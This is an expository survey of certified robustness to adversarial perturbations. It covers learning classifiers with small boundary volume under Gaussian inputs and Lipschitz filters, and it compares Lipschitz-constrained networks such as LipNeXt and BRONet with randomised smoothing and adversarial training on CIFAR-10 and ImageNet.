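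The bound 2Lρ on the range, which follows from a global Lipschitz limit L, is too crude near a sharp boundary. To approximate the unit step with an average error of 0.01, a straight ramp needs a slope of about 10. At ρ = 0.05, the bound is then 1, which is already the largest range the ramp can have. The average range is only about 0.04, because few inputs lie near the ramp.

Lange and colleagues therefore let the permitted slope vary from place to place, by adding one more coordinate a. (They credit the idea to OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol.) The learner fits a polynomial Q(x, a), uses Q(x, 0) for prediction and requires that

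‖∇ₓQ(x, a)‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a,

so that Q never changes faster with x than it rises with a. Under this condition, Q(x, −ρ) ≤ Q(z, 0) ≤ Q(x, ρ) for every z within ρ of x:

1. Follow the straight line from (x, ρ) to (z, 0). Along it, a falls by ρ while the input moves a distance of at most ρ.
2. The fall in a lowers Q at least as fast as the movement of the input can raise it.
3. Hence Q(z, 0) is at most Q(x, ρ). The line from (x, −ρ) to (z, 0) gives the other inequality in the same way.

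Two evaluations of Q thus bound its range over the ball. The paper calls the interval from Q(x, −ρ) to Q(x, ρ) the danger interval, because the label can change only if the threshold lies inside it.

For the unit step, we can use the smooth function Q(x, a) = Φ((x + a)/0.1), which rises equally fast in x and a. At x = 0.3 and ρ = 0.05, the danger interval runs from 0.994 to 0.9998. This excludes the threshold 0.5, so the label is safe. At x = 0.02 with the same ρ, the interval runs from 0.38 to 0.76 and contains 0.5, and the adversary can indeed push this input below zero.

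For a general classifier f, we can construct a suitable Q by taking the function that moves the boundary of f outwards by a distance a, or inwards if a is negative, then averaging it over noise and dropping the high-degree terms. The training labels contain no information about distances to the boundary, but the slope condition makes a behave like such a distance.

The learner minimises the average of |Q(x, 0) − y| under two convex constraints. The average width of the danger interval must be at most a constant times Kρ, and the average squared violation of the slope condition must be tiny. (Dropping terms makes small violations unavoidable.) Averaging over noise then gives valid intervals, widened by ρ at each end, for all but a fraction Kρ/4 of the inputs. Noise of standard deviation σ adds an error of about Kσ, so σ has to be of order ε/K. This choice leads to a running time of

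d^Õ(K²/ε² + K⁴ρ²/ε⁴).

The learner must still choose a threshold. Random thresholds have error opt_K + O(ε) and boundary volume O(Kρ) on average, but perhaps no single threshold achieves both. For example, one might have error 0.10 and boundary volume 0.05, and another 0.14 and 0.01. The learner therefore finds a weighted mixture of at most three thresholds that matches both averages. It then cuts the space into at most 25 parallel strips and uses one threshold in each, choosing the strips so that each threshold receives its weighted share of the errors and of the boundary volume. The label can also change at the cuts, which adds at most about 19ρ to the boundary volume.

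After a rescaling of ε, the resulting classifier has

- classification error at most opt_K + ε;
- boundary volume O(Kρ);
- robust risk at most opt_K + O(Kρ), if the learner sets ε = Kρ. The running time is then d^Õ(1/ρ²).

No classifier with boundary profile K has robust risk below opt_K, so the learner comes within O(Kρ) of the best robust risk in the class. Among these classifiers, near-optimal accuracy therefore requires at most a constant-factor increase in boundary volume. But the constant is large. At ρ = 0.05, the allowance for the cuts alone is 0.96, so the bound is informative only for much smaller ρ.

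For some narrower classes, a proper learner gives robustness automatically. Lange and colleagues report that Tikhonov and Vasilyan (2026) have proper learners for intersections and other combinations of m halfspaces. The guarantees for these learners are relative only to the best member of their own class, whose error may be well above opt_K.

### Repairing a function that someone else supplies

Given an existing function f that may not be Lipschitz, a local Lipschitz filter answers queries to a Lipschitz function close to f. It computes only the values requested and leaves f unchanged if f is already Lipschitz. One use is in private data analysis, where a curator adds noise in proportion to a statistic's Lipschitz constant before releasing the result. A client might understate that constant to extract private information. The curator cannot easily check it, because deciding whether a function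 given as a circuit on a finite grid has Lipschitz constant at most c is NP-hard.

Jha and Raskhodnikova built the first such filter for functions on a grid with n points along each of d axes. It takes time of order (log n + 1)ᵈ, and Awasthi and colleagues proved that exponential growth in d is unavoidable for functions of unbounded range. In *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions*, Lange, Linder and colleagues (2023) get around this result by limiting the values to [0, B]. Their filter takes time d^O(B), up to a power of log n, and with high probability it changes at most twice as many values as necessary. They also show that, on strings of d bits, every filter needs at least (d/B)^Ω(B) queries to f for some functions. The running time is therefore polynomial in d for fixed B but exponential when B is proportional to d.

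This lower bound does not apply to the vote correction for Gaussian inputs. The bound is for filters, which have to accept any function and preserve every Lipschitz one exactly, whereas the vote correction starts from a polynomial with a tiny gradient defect and only has to stay close to that polynomial on average.

Testable sanitisation is the corresponding task for classifiers. In *Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry*, Zampetakis (2026) presents joint work on this task with Cai, Mamali, Sotiraki and Yu. The motivating example is a bank that buys a loan-approval classifier from an outside company. The algorithm can query the classifier and sample the data. It must either reject the classifier or return a similar one with small boundary volume, and it may not reject a classifier that meets the promised conditions.

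According to Lange and colleagues, this method assumes nothing about the distribution of the data, but the radius of protection shrinks by a factor of about √d. For 784-pixel images, a classifier promised to be robust at radius 0.28 would be protected only at about 0.01. Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can avoid this loss without assumptions about the data. The permitted disagreement with the original classifier also depends on the boundary volume, so high accuracy requires further conditions.

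For Gaussian inputs, another way to replace an untrusted classifier is to label fresh Gaussian inputs with it and run the algorithm from *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* on the labelled data. The replacement has boundary volume O(Kρ) whether or not the original was robust. It makes nearly the same predictions as the original if the original was close to some classifier with boundary profile K.

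### Lower bounds and the role of Gaussian inputs

The large exponents of d are probably unavoidable. The evidence concerns statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through averages of bounded functions of (x, y), each correct up to a chosen tolerance. Many learning methods, including polynomial regression, can be implemented this way. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove for a wide range of classes that if approximating them to within ε requires polynomials of degree k, then a statistical-query learner needs either a tolerance of d^(−Ω(k)) or a number of queries exponential in some power of d. Answering a query that precisely from samples takes about d^Ω(k) examples.

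The table compares exponents of d, ignoring constants and logarithms. The third column gives the exponent in the running time of the robust classification algorithm for the largest useful ρ.

| Class | K | Robust learner | Statistical-query lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classifiers with boundary profile K | K | K²/ε⁴ | K²/ε² |
| Euclidean balls | constant | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε² |
| Intersections of m halfspaces | √(log m) | (log m)/ε⁴ | (log m)/(log log m) + 1/ε² |
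| Any combination of m halfspaces | m | m²/ε⁴ | m²/ε² |

When ρ is at most of order ε/K, the ε⁴ in the third column becomes ε². The robust learner then matches the lower bound for the full class, even though that bound applies to learners that ignore robustness. For convex sets, K can be of order d^(1/4), so the running time and the lower bound are both exponential in √d.

Lipschitz regression has a similar limit. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a statistical-query lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε) for agnostically learning a single ReLU unit under root-mean-square error. A ReLU unit whose weight vector has length 1 is 1-Lipschitz, so competing with all 1-Lipschitz functions is at least as hard.

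Robust learning can be computationally harder than ordinary learning. By the theorem of Hanneke and Shaeiri, any large worst-case gap in difficulty between the two must come from computation, not from the number of examples. Lange and Vasilyan cite 2019 work by Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn, and by Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan. Both groups constructed classes and perturbation sets with such a computational gap, under standard hardness assumptions. The 2026 algorithm shows that there is no comparable gap for classifiers with boundary profile K when inputs are Gaussian and the adversary makes small Euclidean moves.

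Even ordinary agnostic learning of halfspaces is computationally intractable without an assumption about the inputs, as noted in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026). A learner cannot simply check that its inputs are Gaussian, because according to *Testable Testing* (2026) this requires prohibitive resources. In 2023, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proposed testable learning, which avoids the check. The algorithm may reject the data, but it must accept Gaussian inputs, and its accuracy guarantee holds whenever it accepts. The two *Geometrically Constrained Learning* algorithms have no such safeguard.

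Both proofs rely on the Gaussian assumption, which ensures that noise-averaged functions are close to polynomials of moderate degree, that only a small share of inputs is exceptional, and that a function with a small boundary changes little under noise. For classification, Lange and colleagues extend their theorem to strongly log-concave distributions, whose density falls off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. The extension relies on an approximation theorem that Bizeul and Klartag announced in September 2026. On other data, the accuracy and boundary-volume guarantees may both fail. The ideal vote correction in the regression algorithm still produces a 1-Lipschitz function, because that part of the proof assumes nothing about the input distribution.

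## Lipschitz-constrained neural networks in practice

The learning algorithms with guarantees for Gaussian inputs are far too slow for images. Practitioners instead train neural networks and limit the Lipschitz constant layer by layer. Nothing guarantees that training finds an accurate function, but every prediction still has a certified radius if the limit L is correct.

### Multiplying the layers' constants

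A feed-forward network alternates linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix W of weights and add a fixed vector, with activation functions such as ReLU. Under Euclidean distance, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is ‖W‖, the spectral norm of its weights. ReLU has constant 1. If a layer g follows a layer f, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(z))‖ ≤ Lip(g)·‖f(x) − f(z)‖ ≤ Lip(g)·Lip(f)·‖x − z‖.

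The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the product of its layers' constants, which *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls the "trivial bound".

The product of the layer norms can exceed the network's true Lipschitz constant even in tiny networks. The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is a network with two hidden units. Its first layer has weights 1 and −1 and its second has weights 1 and 1, so each layer has norm √2 and the product is 2. But |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, because only one of the two units is active at a time.

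The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can exceed the network's true constant by any factor. Suppose the first layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and the second layer, after a ReLU, multiplies the first value by 0.1 and the second by 10. The network returns ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), so its constant is 1, but the product is 10 × 10 = 100 because each layer stretches a different direction tenfold. Certified radii based on this product would be 100 times too small. Small overestimates also compound in deep networks. If each of 20 layers inflates the bound by 20%, the result is about 38 times too large.

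### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, study about the simplest network one could ask for:

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x).

Its Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector that one can make by adding up some of the aᵣ:

1. The slope of f at a point is the sum of the aᵣ whose units are active there, so the constant is at most the length of the longest such sum.
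2. Let S be the set of units with the longest sum, and let u be the vector of length 1 in the direction of that sum. ReLU(t) is never below t or 0, so f(u) is at least the sum of aᵣ·u over S, which is the length in question. Since f(0) = 0, f rises by at least that much over a distance of 1.

With 30 units there are about a billion sums to compare, and with 300 units about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that deciding whether the constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, even though f is convex, which makes other problems, such as finding its minimum, easy. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) had already proved NP-hardness for general ReLU networks with one hidden layer. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), even estimating the Lipschitz constant to within a constant factor is NP-hard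 for networks with two hidden layers.

Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, can give a tighter upper bound than the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants by using the fact that the slope of a ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. But most certified networks don't need a tighter bound, because their designers choose layers for which the product is nearly exact.

### Penalties, normalisation and orthogonal layers

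The singular values of a matrix W are the factors by which it stretches its principal directions, and the largest is ‖W‖. If all are 1, W is orthogonal and preserves every length, since WᵀW = I gives ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖².

One way to keep a weight matrix W close to orthogonal is to penalise the squared entries of WᵀW − I, a method Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017. Brau and colleagues point out that, with the right step size, a gradient step on this penalty replaces each singular value s by s(3 − s²)/2. Starting from 0.5, successive steps give 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. But in real training the classification loss keeps pulling the weights away from orthogonality, and there is time for only a few such steps per update. The weights end up nearly orthogonal, so a valid certificate has to use their actual norms.

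Spectral normalisation divides W by an estimate of ‖W‖. The usual estimate comes from power iteration, which multiplies a random vector by W and Wᵀ in turn until it lines up with the direction that W stretches most. Stopping early gives a value below the true norm, and the certified radius is then too large. (An alternative called Gram iteration approaches the norm from above and avoids this error.)

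Normalisation also leaves the smaller singular values below 1. If W has singular values 2 and 0.5, normalisation changes them to 1 and 0.25. A signal that lies along the weaker direction in ten such layers shrinks to about a millionth of its size, and so does the gradient used for training. Lébé and colleagues therefore keep all singular values of their object detector close to 1.

Orthogonal layers prevent this shrinkage. They also remove the mismatch in the second example above, because they stretch no direction more than another. To train one, we can write its weight matrix as W = exp(θ − θᵀ), where θ is an unrestricted square matrix and exp is the matrix exponential. In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ has entries 0, −a, a and 0, and W is the rotation by the angle a. Gradient descent can change θ freely while W stays orthogonal. The Cayley transform also keeps W orthogonal, using a matrix inversion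 instead of the exponential, but Luo and colleagues note that it cannot produce an orthogonal matrix with eigenvalue −1.

Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights (a kernel) at every position. A Fourier transform turns a convolution into a separate matrix for each frequency, and a designer can make each matrix orthogonal, though this takes considerable computation.

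In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) keep W orthogonal without using θ. They start from an orthogonal W and, at each training step, multiply it by the exponential of a small antisymmetric matrix, which is also orthogonal. Because the steps are small, two to four terms of the exponential's power series are usually enough. They reset W to the nearest orthogonal matrix once per pass through the data. They also replace convolutions with one-pixel shifts of some of the image's channels.

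A length-preserving convolution on one channel can only shift the image and perhaps change its sign. Suppose the convolution has weights a, b, c along a line. Because it preserves all lengths, it also keeps perpendicular inputs perpendicular. Two inputs with a single bright pixel each, two places apart, are perpendicular, and their outputs overlap at only one pixel, where the product is a·c. This product must be 0, so a or c is 0, and the same argument shows that one of the remaining two weights is also 0. When Hu and colleagues switched the shifts off, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

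Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to constrain. Their attention layers average the inputs using weights that depend on products of inputs, so the slope grows without limit as the inputs grow. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) modifies the architecture to obtain a bound. A transformer with a constant below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text, and one with a constant below 10 reached 21% on internet text. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

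### ReLU and sorting

Keeping every layer's norm at 1 or below restricts ReLU networks more than the Lipschitz limit itself does. Take |x| again, which has Lipschitz constant 1. Suppose a network with one hidden layer has input weights w and output weights v, both of length at most 1.

1. When x is large and positive, only the units with wᵢ > 0 are active, and the slope is the sum of vᵢwᵢ over them. When x is large and negative, only the units with wᵢ < 0 are active.
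2. Write v₊ and w₊ for the weights of the first group and v₋ and w₋ for those of the second. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a slope of s on the right and −s on the left requires s ≤ ‖v₊‖·‖w₊‖ and s ≤ ‖v₋‖·‖w₋‖.
3. The two products add up to at most ‖v‖·‖w‖ ≤ 1, so s ≤ 1/2.

The closest such a network can get to |x| is |x|/2. The margins are half as large as they could be, while the certificate still uses L = 1, so the certified radii are halved too. Extra layers can raise the slope (a second hidden layer allows 0.55·|x|, for example), but the network still cannot represent |x| exactly. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved in 2019 that norm-constrained stacks of ReLU layers cannot represent |x| while preserving the length of the gradient.

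Their replacement, GroupSort, divides the hidden values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting rearranges the values without changing any of them. With groups of two, it turns (a, b) into (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Let the hidden-layer weights w and the output weights v both equal (1, −1)/√2. The hidden values are then x/√2 and −x/√2, sorting gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and the output is |x|. Both layers have norm 1, so the product bound is 1, which is exactly the Lipschitz constant of |x|.

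These networks are expressive because they can take maxima and minima. McShane's formula builds a Lipschitz function as a minimum of cones, and each cone is a maximum of linear functions. The approximation theorem of Anil and colleagues rests on a similar idea, but it measures distance by the largest change in any coordinate. Under that distance, a matrix has the same Lipschitz constant as its steepest row, so a layer can compute many linear functions at once without raising the constant. Under Euclidean distance, a matrix made of two copies of a row of length 1 has constant √2. Brau and colleagues therefore caution that the theorem does not transfer directly to Euclidean certificates. The known theorems also cover only networks with a single output.

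Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that, even with ReLU activations, 1-Lipschitz residual networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded closed region. A residual layer adds its input to its output, so it can compute x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|.

### What current networks achieve

The strongest results for Lipschitz networks come from LipNeXt and from BRONet, which Lai and colleagues published in 2025. On CIFAR-10, both trained on additional images from a generative model, but only BRONet did so on ImageNet.

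Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) hold the CIFAR-10 record for adversarial training. According to Brau and colleagues, the record is 74% accuracy under attacks that may change every pixel value by up to 8/255, achieved after training on 300 million generated images. Chiron and colleagues provide a comparison on equal terms by training an ordinary network, ResNet-18, against Euclidean attacks of size 0.5.

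Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input and can certify any network. In 2022 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a generative model to remove the noise before classifying, and certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still ranks smoothing and Lipschitz networks together as the leading methods for Euclidean certificates. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 84.3% on CIFAR-10 for attacks that change the pixel values by at most 0.5 in total.

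| Method | Dataset | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Radius and distance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 0.14, Euclidean | Proof |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7 | 55.8 | 0.42, Euclidean | Proof |
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 0.14, Euclidean | Proof |
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | 68 million | 87.2 | 54.5 | 0.42, Euclidean | Proof |
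| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 0.14, Euclidean | Proof |
| LipNeXt, trained for radius 1 | ImageNet | 2 billion | 41.0 | 22.4 | 1, Euclidean | Proof |
| BRONet | ImageNet | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | 0.14, Euclidean | Proof |
| Smoothing with denoising | ImageNet | – | – | 71 | 0.5, Euclidean | Proof with a small chance of error |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | CIFAR-10 | – | – | 84.3 | 0.5, sum of changes | Calculation on a linearised network |
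| Adversarial training, record | CIFAR-10 | – | – | 74 | 8/255, largest change | Survived known attacks |
| Adversarial training, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 11 million | 87.0 | 61.9 | 0.5, Euclidean | Survived known attacks |

The radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a Euclidean change of 0.14 spread evenly across them alters each by 0.0025, less than one step on the 256-level brightness scale. The record for adversarial training is against a much stronger adversary, who can change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74. A guarantee against changes whose sizes sum to at most 0.5 covers all Euclidean changes only up to 0.009.

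Smoothing does far better than Lipschitz networks on ImageNet, where its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 exceeds LipNeXt's accuracy on unaltered images. However, Hu and colleagues estimate that it needs thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network per image at test time, which is why most evaluations use at most 1,000 images. The certificate is also statistical, with an error rate that researchers usually keep below 0.1%. The Laplace-bridged method is faster because it calculates the effect of the noise instead of sampling it, but the reliability of its figures depends on how well a local linear approximation matches the network.

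The theorems behind robustness certificates concern real numbers, but computers round, so the guarantees may not hold for the code that runs. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who formally verified a certification program and found exploitable flaws in the reference code of an earlier method. In one demonstration, that code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but attacks within this radius succeeded more often than the certificate allowed. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in 16-bit arithmetic, which makes it fast, but Brau and colleagues warn that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

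### Letting confidence set the limit

Chiron and colleagues' own method, LiST, chooses L during training instead of fixing it in advance:

1. Hold back a tenth of the training images and train on the rest for one epoch.
2. On the held-back images, find the number T by which one should divide the scores so that the network's stated confidence best fits its results. An overconfident network has T > 1.
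3. Replace L by L/T and repeat until L settles.

On CIFAR-10, L settled within 3% of the same value, about 35, whether it started at 0.01 or at 10. It settled at 25 on CIFAR-100 and at 15 on Tiny-ImageNet.

Subtracting an offset from the correct class's score during training trades accuracy for robustness, because the network then needs a larger lead to reach the same loss. Without an offset, accuracy was 86.6%, accuracy under Euclidean attacks of size 0.5 was 43.3%, and certified accuracy at radius 0.14 was 34.5%. An offset of 3 changed these figures to 76.9%, 53.0% and 63.1%. Fixing L = 4, the most robust of the limits compared earlier, had given 78.2%, 51.8% and 62.1%, so a lower limit and a stricter loss produce similar results. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 is ten points more accurate than the network with offset 3 on unaltered images and nine points more accurate under attack,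 but it has no certificate.

They also varied the amount of training data, without an offset:

| Training images | L reached | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 52.5 | 33.5 | 30.1 |
| 5,000 | 12.9 | 71.7 | 39.6 | 37.4 |
| 10,000 | 15.7 | 77.4 | 41.1 | 37.6 |
| 25,000 | 27.1 | 83.7 | 42.4 | 30.1 |
| 50,000 | 34.7 | 86.9 | 41.5 | 25.8 |

With more data, LiST permits steeper functions, and beyond 10,000 images the gain goes almost entirely into ordinary accuracy. (Certified accuracy is unstable at such high limits. The 25.8% in the last row compares with an average of 34.5% in the main experiment.)

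### Prototype classifiers with a sampled limit

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* describes an approach that needs less computation. A network φ maps each image to a short vector. The classifier compares this vector with those of ten stored images, one prototype per class, and returns the class of the nearest. If the nearest and second-nearest prototypes are at distances p and q, the label stays the same when the vector moves by up to (q − p)/2, and therefore when the image moves by up to (q − p)/(2L), where L is the Lipschitz constant of φ.

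To keep L small, the researchers add random noise to each training image x to get a neighbour z, and penalise

max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖² − L²·‖x − z‖²).

They trained networks with and without this penalty and combined each with three classifiers: prototypes, a linear layer and a support vector machine, which maximises the margin. The limit was L = 0.032.

On MNIST, the prototype classifier with the penalty kept 53% accuracy when an attack could change every pixel by 0.2, while all models without the penalty fell to almost zero. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 98.1%, compared with 97.8% without the penalty. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 76.5% and improved robustness to pixelwise attacks, but the average Euclidean change needed to alter the prediction stayed at 0.194. On Imagenette, which consists of ten easy classes from ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.2%,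 and this average change rose only from 0.387 to 0.414, which is within the variation between runs.

None of this robustness is proven. The trained networks violated the limit on 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and on 95% on CIFAR-10. Sampling random neighbours is also a weak test of the Lipschitz constant in high dimension. Suppose φ measures a single direction in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images, with slope 1. A random move has only about 1/28 of its length along that direction, so the typical sampled slope is 0.036, although L = 1. The average slope of 0.028 that the researchers measured on MNIST therefore does not rule out a true constant near 0.8.

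Nine settings of L between 0 and 1 gave little control over the result. Above about 0.7 the penalty was inactive, since ordinary training already kept the sampled slopes lower, and the training curves for L = 0.032 and L = 0 were almost identical. The researchers also report that in early experiments they mistakenly left the penalty in the loss that the attack algorithm was meant to increase. This mistake, which others could easily repeat, misdirected the attack and made the classifier look much more robust than it was.

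### Explanations for the remaining gap

Certified accuracy can be low because the network misclassifies unaltered images, because alterations within the radius would change its predictions, or because the bound is too loose to prove that they wouldn't. Only the last is a fault of the certificate. On ImageNet, LipNeXt misclassifies 43% of unaltered images and classifies another 16% correctly but without certification at radius 0.14, so a perfect certificate could raise certified accuracy by at most 16 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 the figures are 7% and 11%, but at radius 0.42 the correct but uncertified share rises to 37%, and nobody knows how much of that is due to a loose bound.

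Chiron and colleagues' networks with fixed Lipschitz limits suggest that loose bounds explain much of the gap in weakly constrained networks but little of it in strongly constrained ones. The true robust accuracy at radius 0.14 must lie between the certified and the clean accuracy. For L = 1 this range is only 56% to 63%, so the bound is nearly tight. For L = 128 the certified accuracy is 0.8%, yet 33% of images withstood an attack more than three times as large.

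Capacity matters on large datasets. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on 400 ImageNet classes and certified it at radius 1. Widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 32 to 128 layers raised certified accuracy only from 26.2% to 26.8%. Béthune and colleagues' 1-Lipschitz network could memorise random labels, but fitting labels with a wide margin is harder. The law of robustness suggests that smooth fits take many more parameters, though it strictly applies only to networks that fit noise.

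For CIFAR-10, the evidence suggests that certified accuracy is limited by the amount of training data. Adding generated images raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt at radius 0.42 from 43.3% to 54.9%, and its clean accuracy from 85.0% to 88.2%. BRONet gained 12 points at the same radius. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy. Chiron and colleagues found that certified accuracy fell as the data grew, but this doesn't contradict the estimate, because LiST also raised L. Adversarial training needs data and computing power on a similar scale. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate that raising robust accuracy from 74% to the plateau of about 90% would take roughly a billion times as much computation.

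The loss determines where on the curve a network ends up. AOL, an older network trained to favour large margins, certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.42 without generated images. This is more than LipNeXt certifies under the same conditions, but AOL's clean accuracy is only 71.6%. LipNeXt's two ImageNet models show the same trade-off, since training for radius 1 instead of 0.14 lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. A better choice of loss can correct a network that is too flat or too steep for its purpose. In these experiments, though, changing the loss mostly exchanged clean accuracy for certified accuracy or the reverse, while more data and larger networks improved both.

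The effect of enlarging a network also depends on its training data. Without generated images, quadrupling LipNeXt's parameters on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.42 by 2.6 points, a drop that Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With generated images, doubling the parameters again improved every accuracy figure. On ImageNet, generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy from 37.6% to 40.7%, but Hu and colleagues have not yet reported a two-billion-parameter model trained with them.
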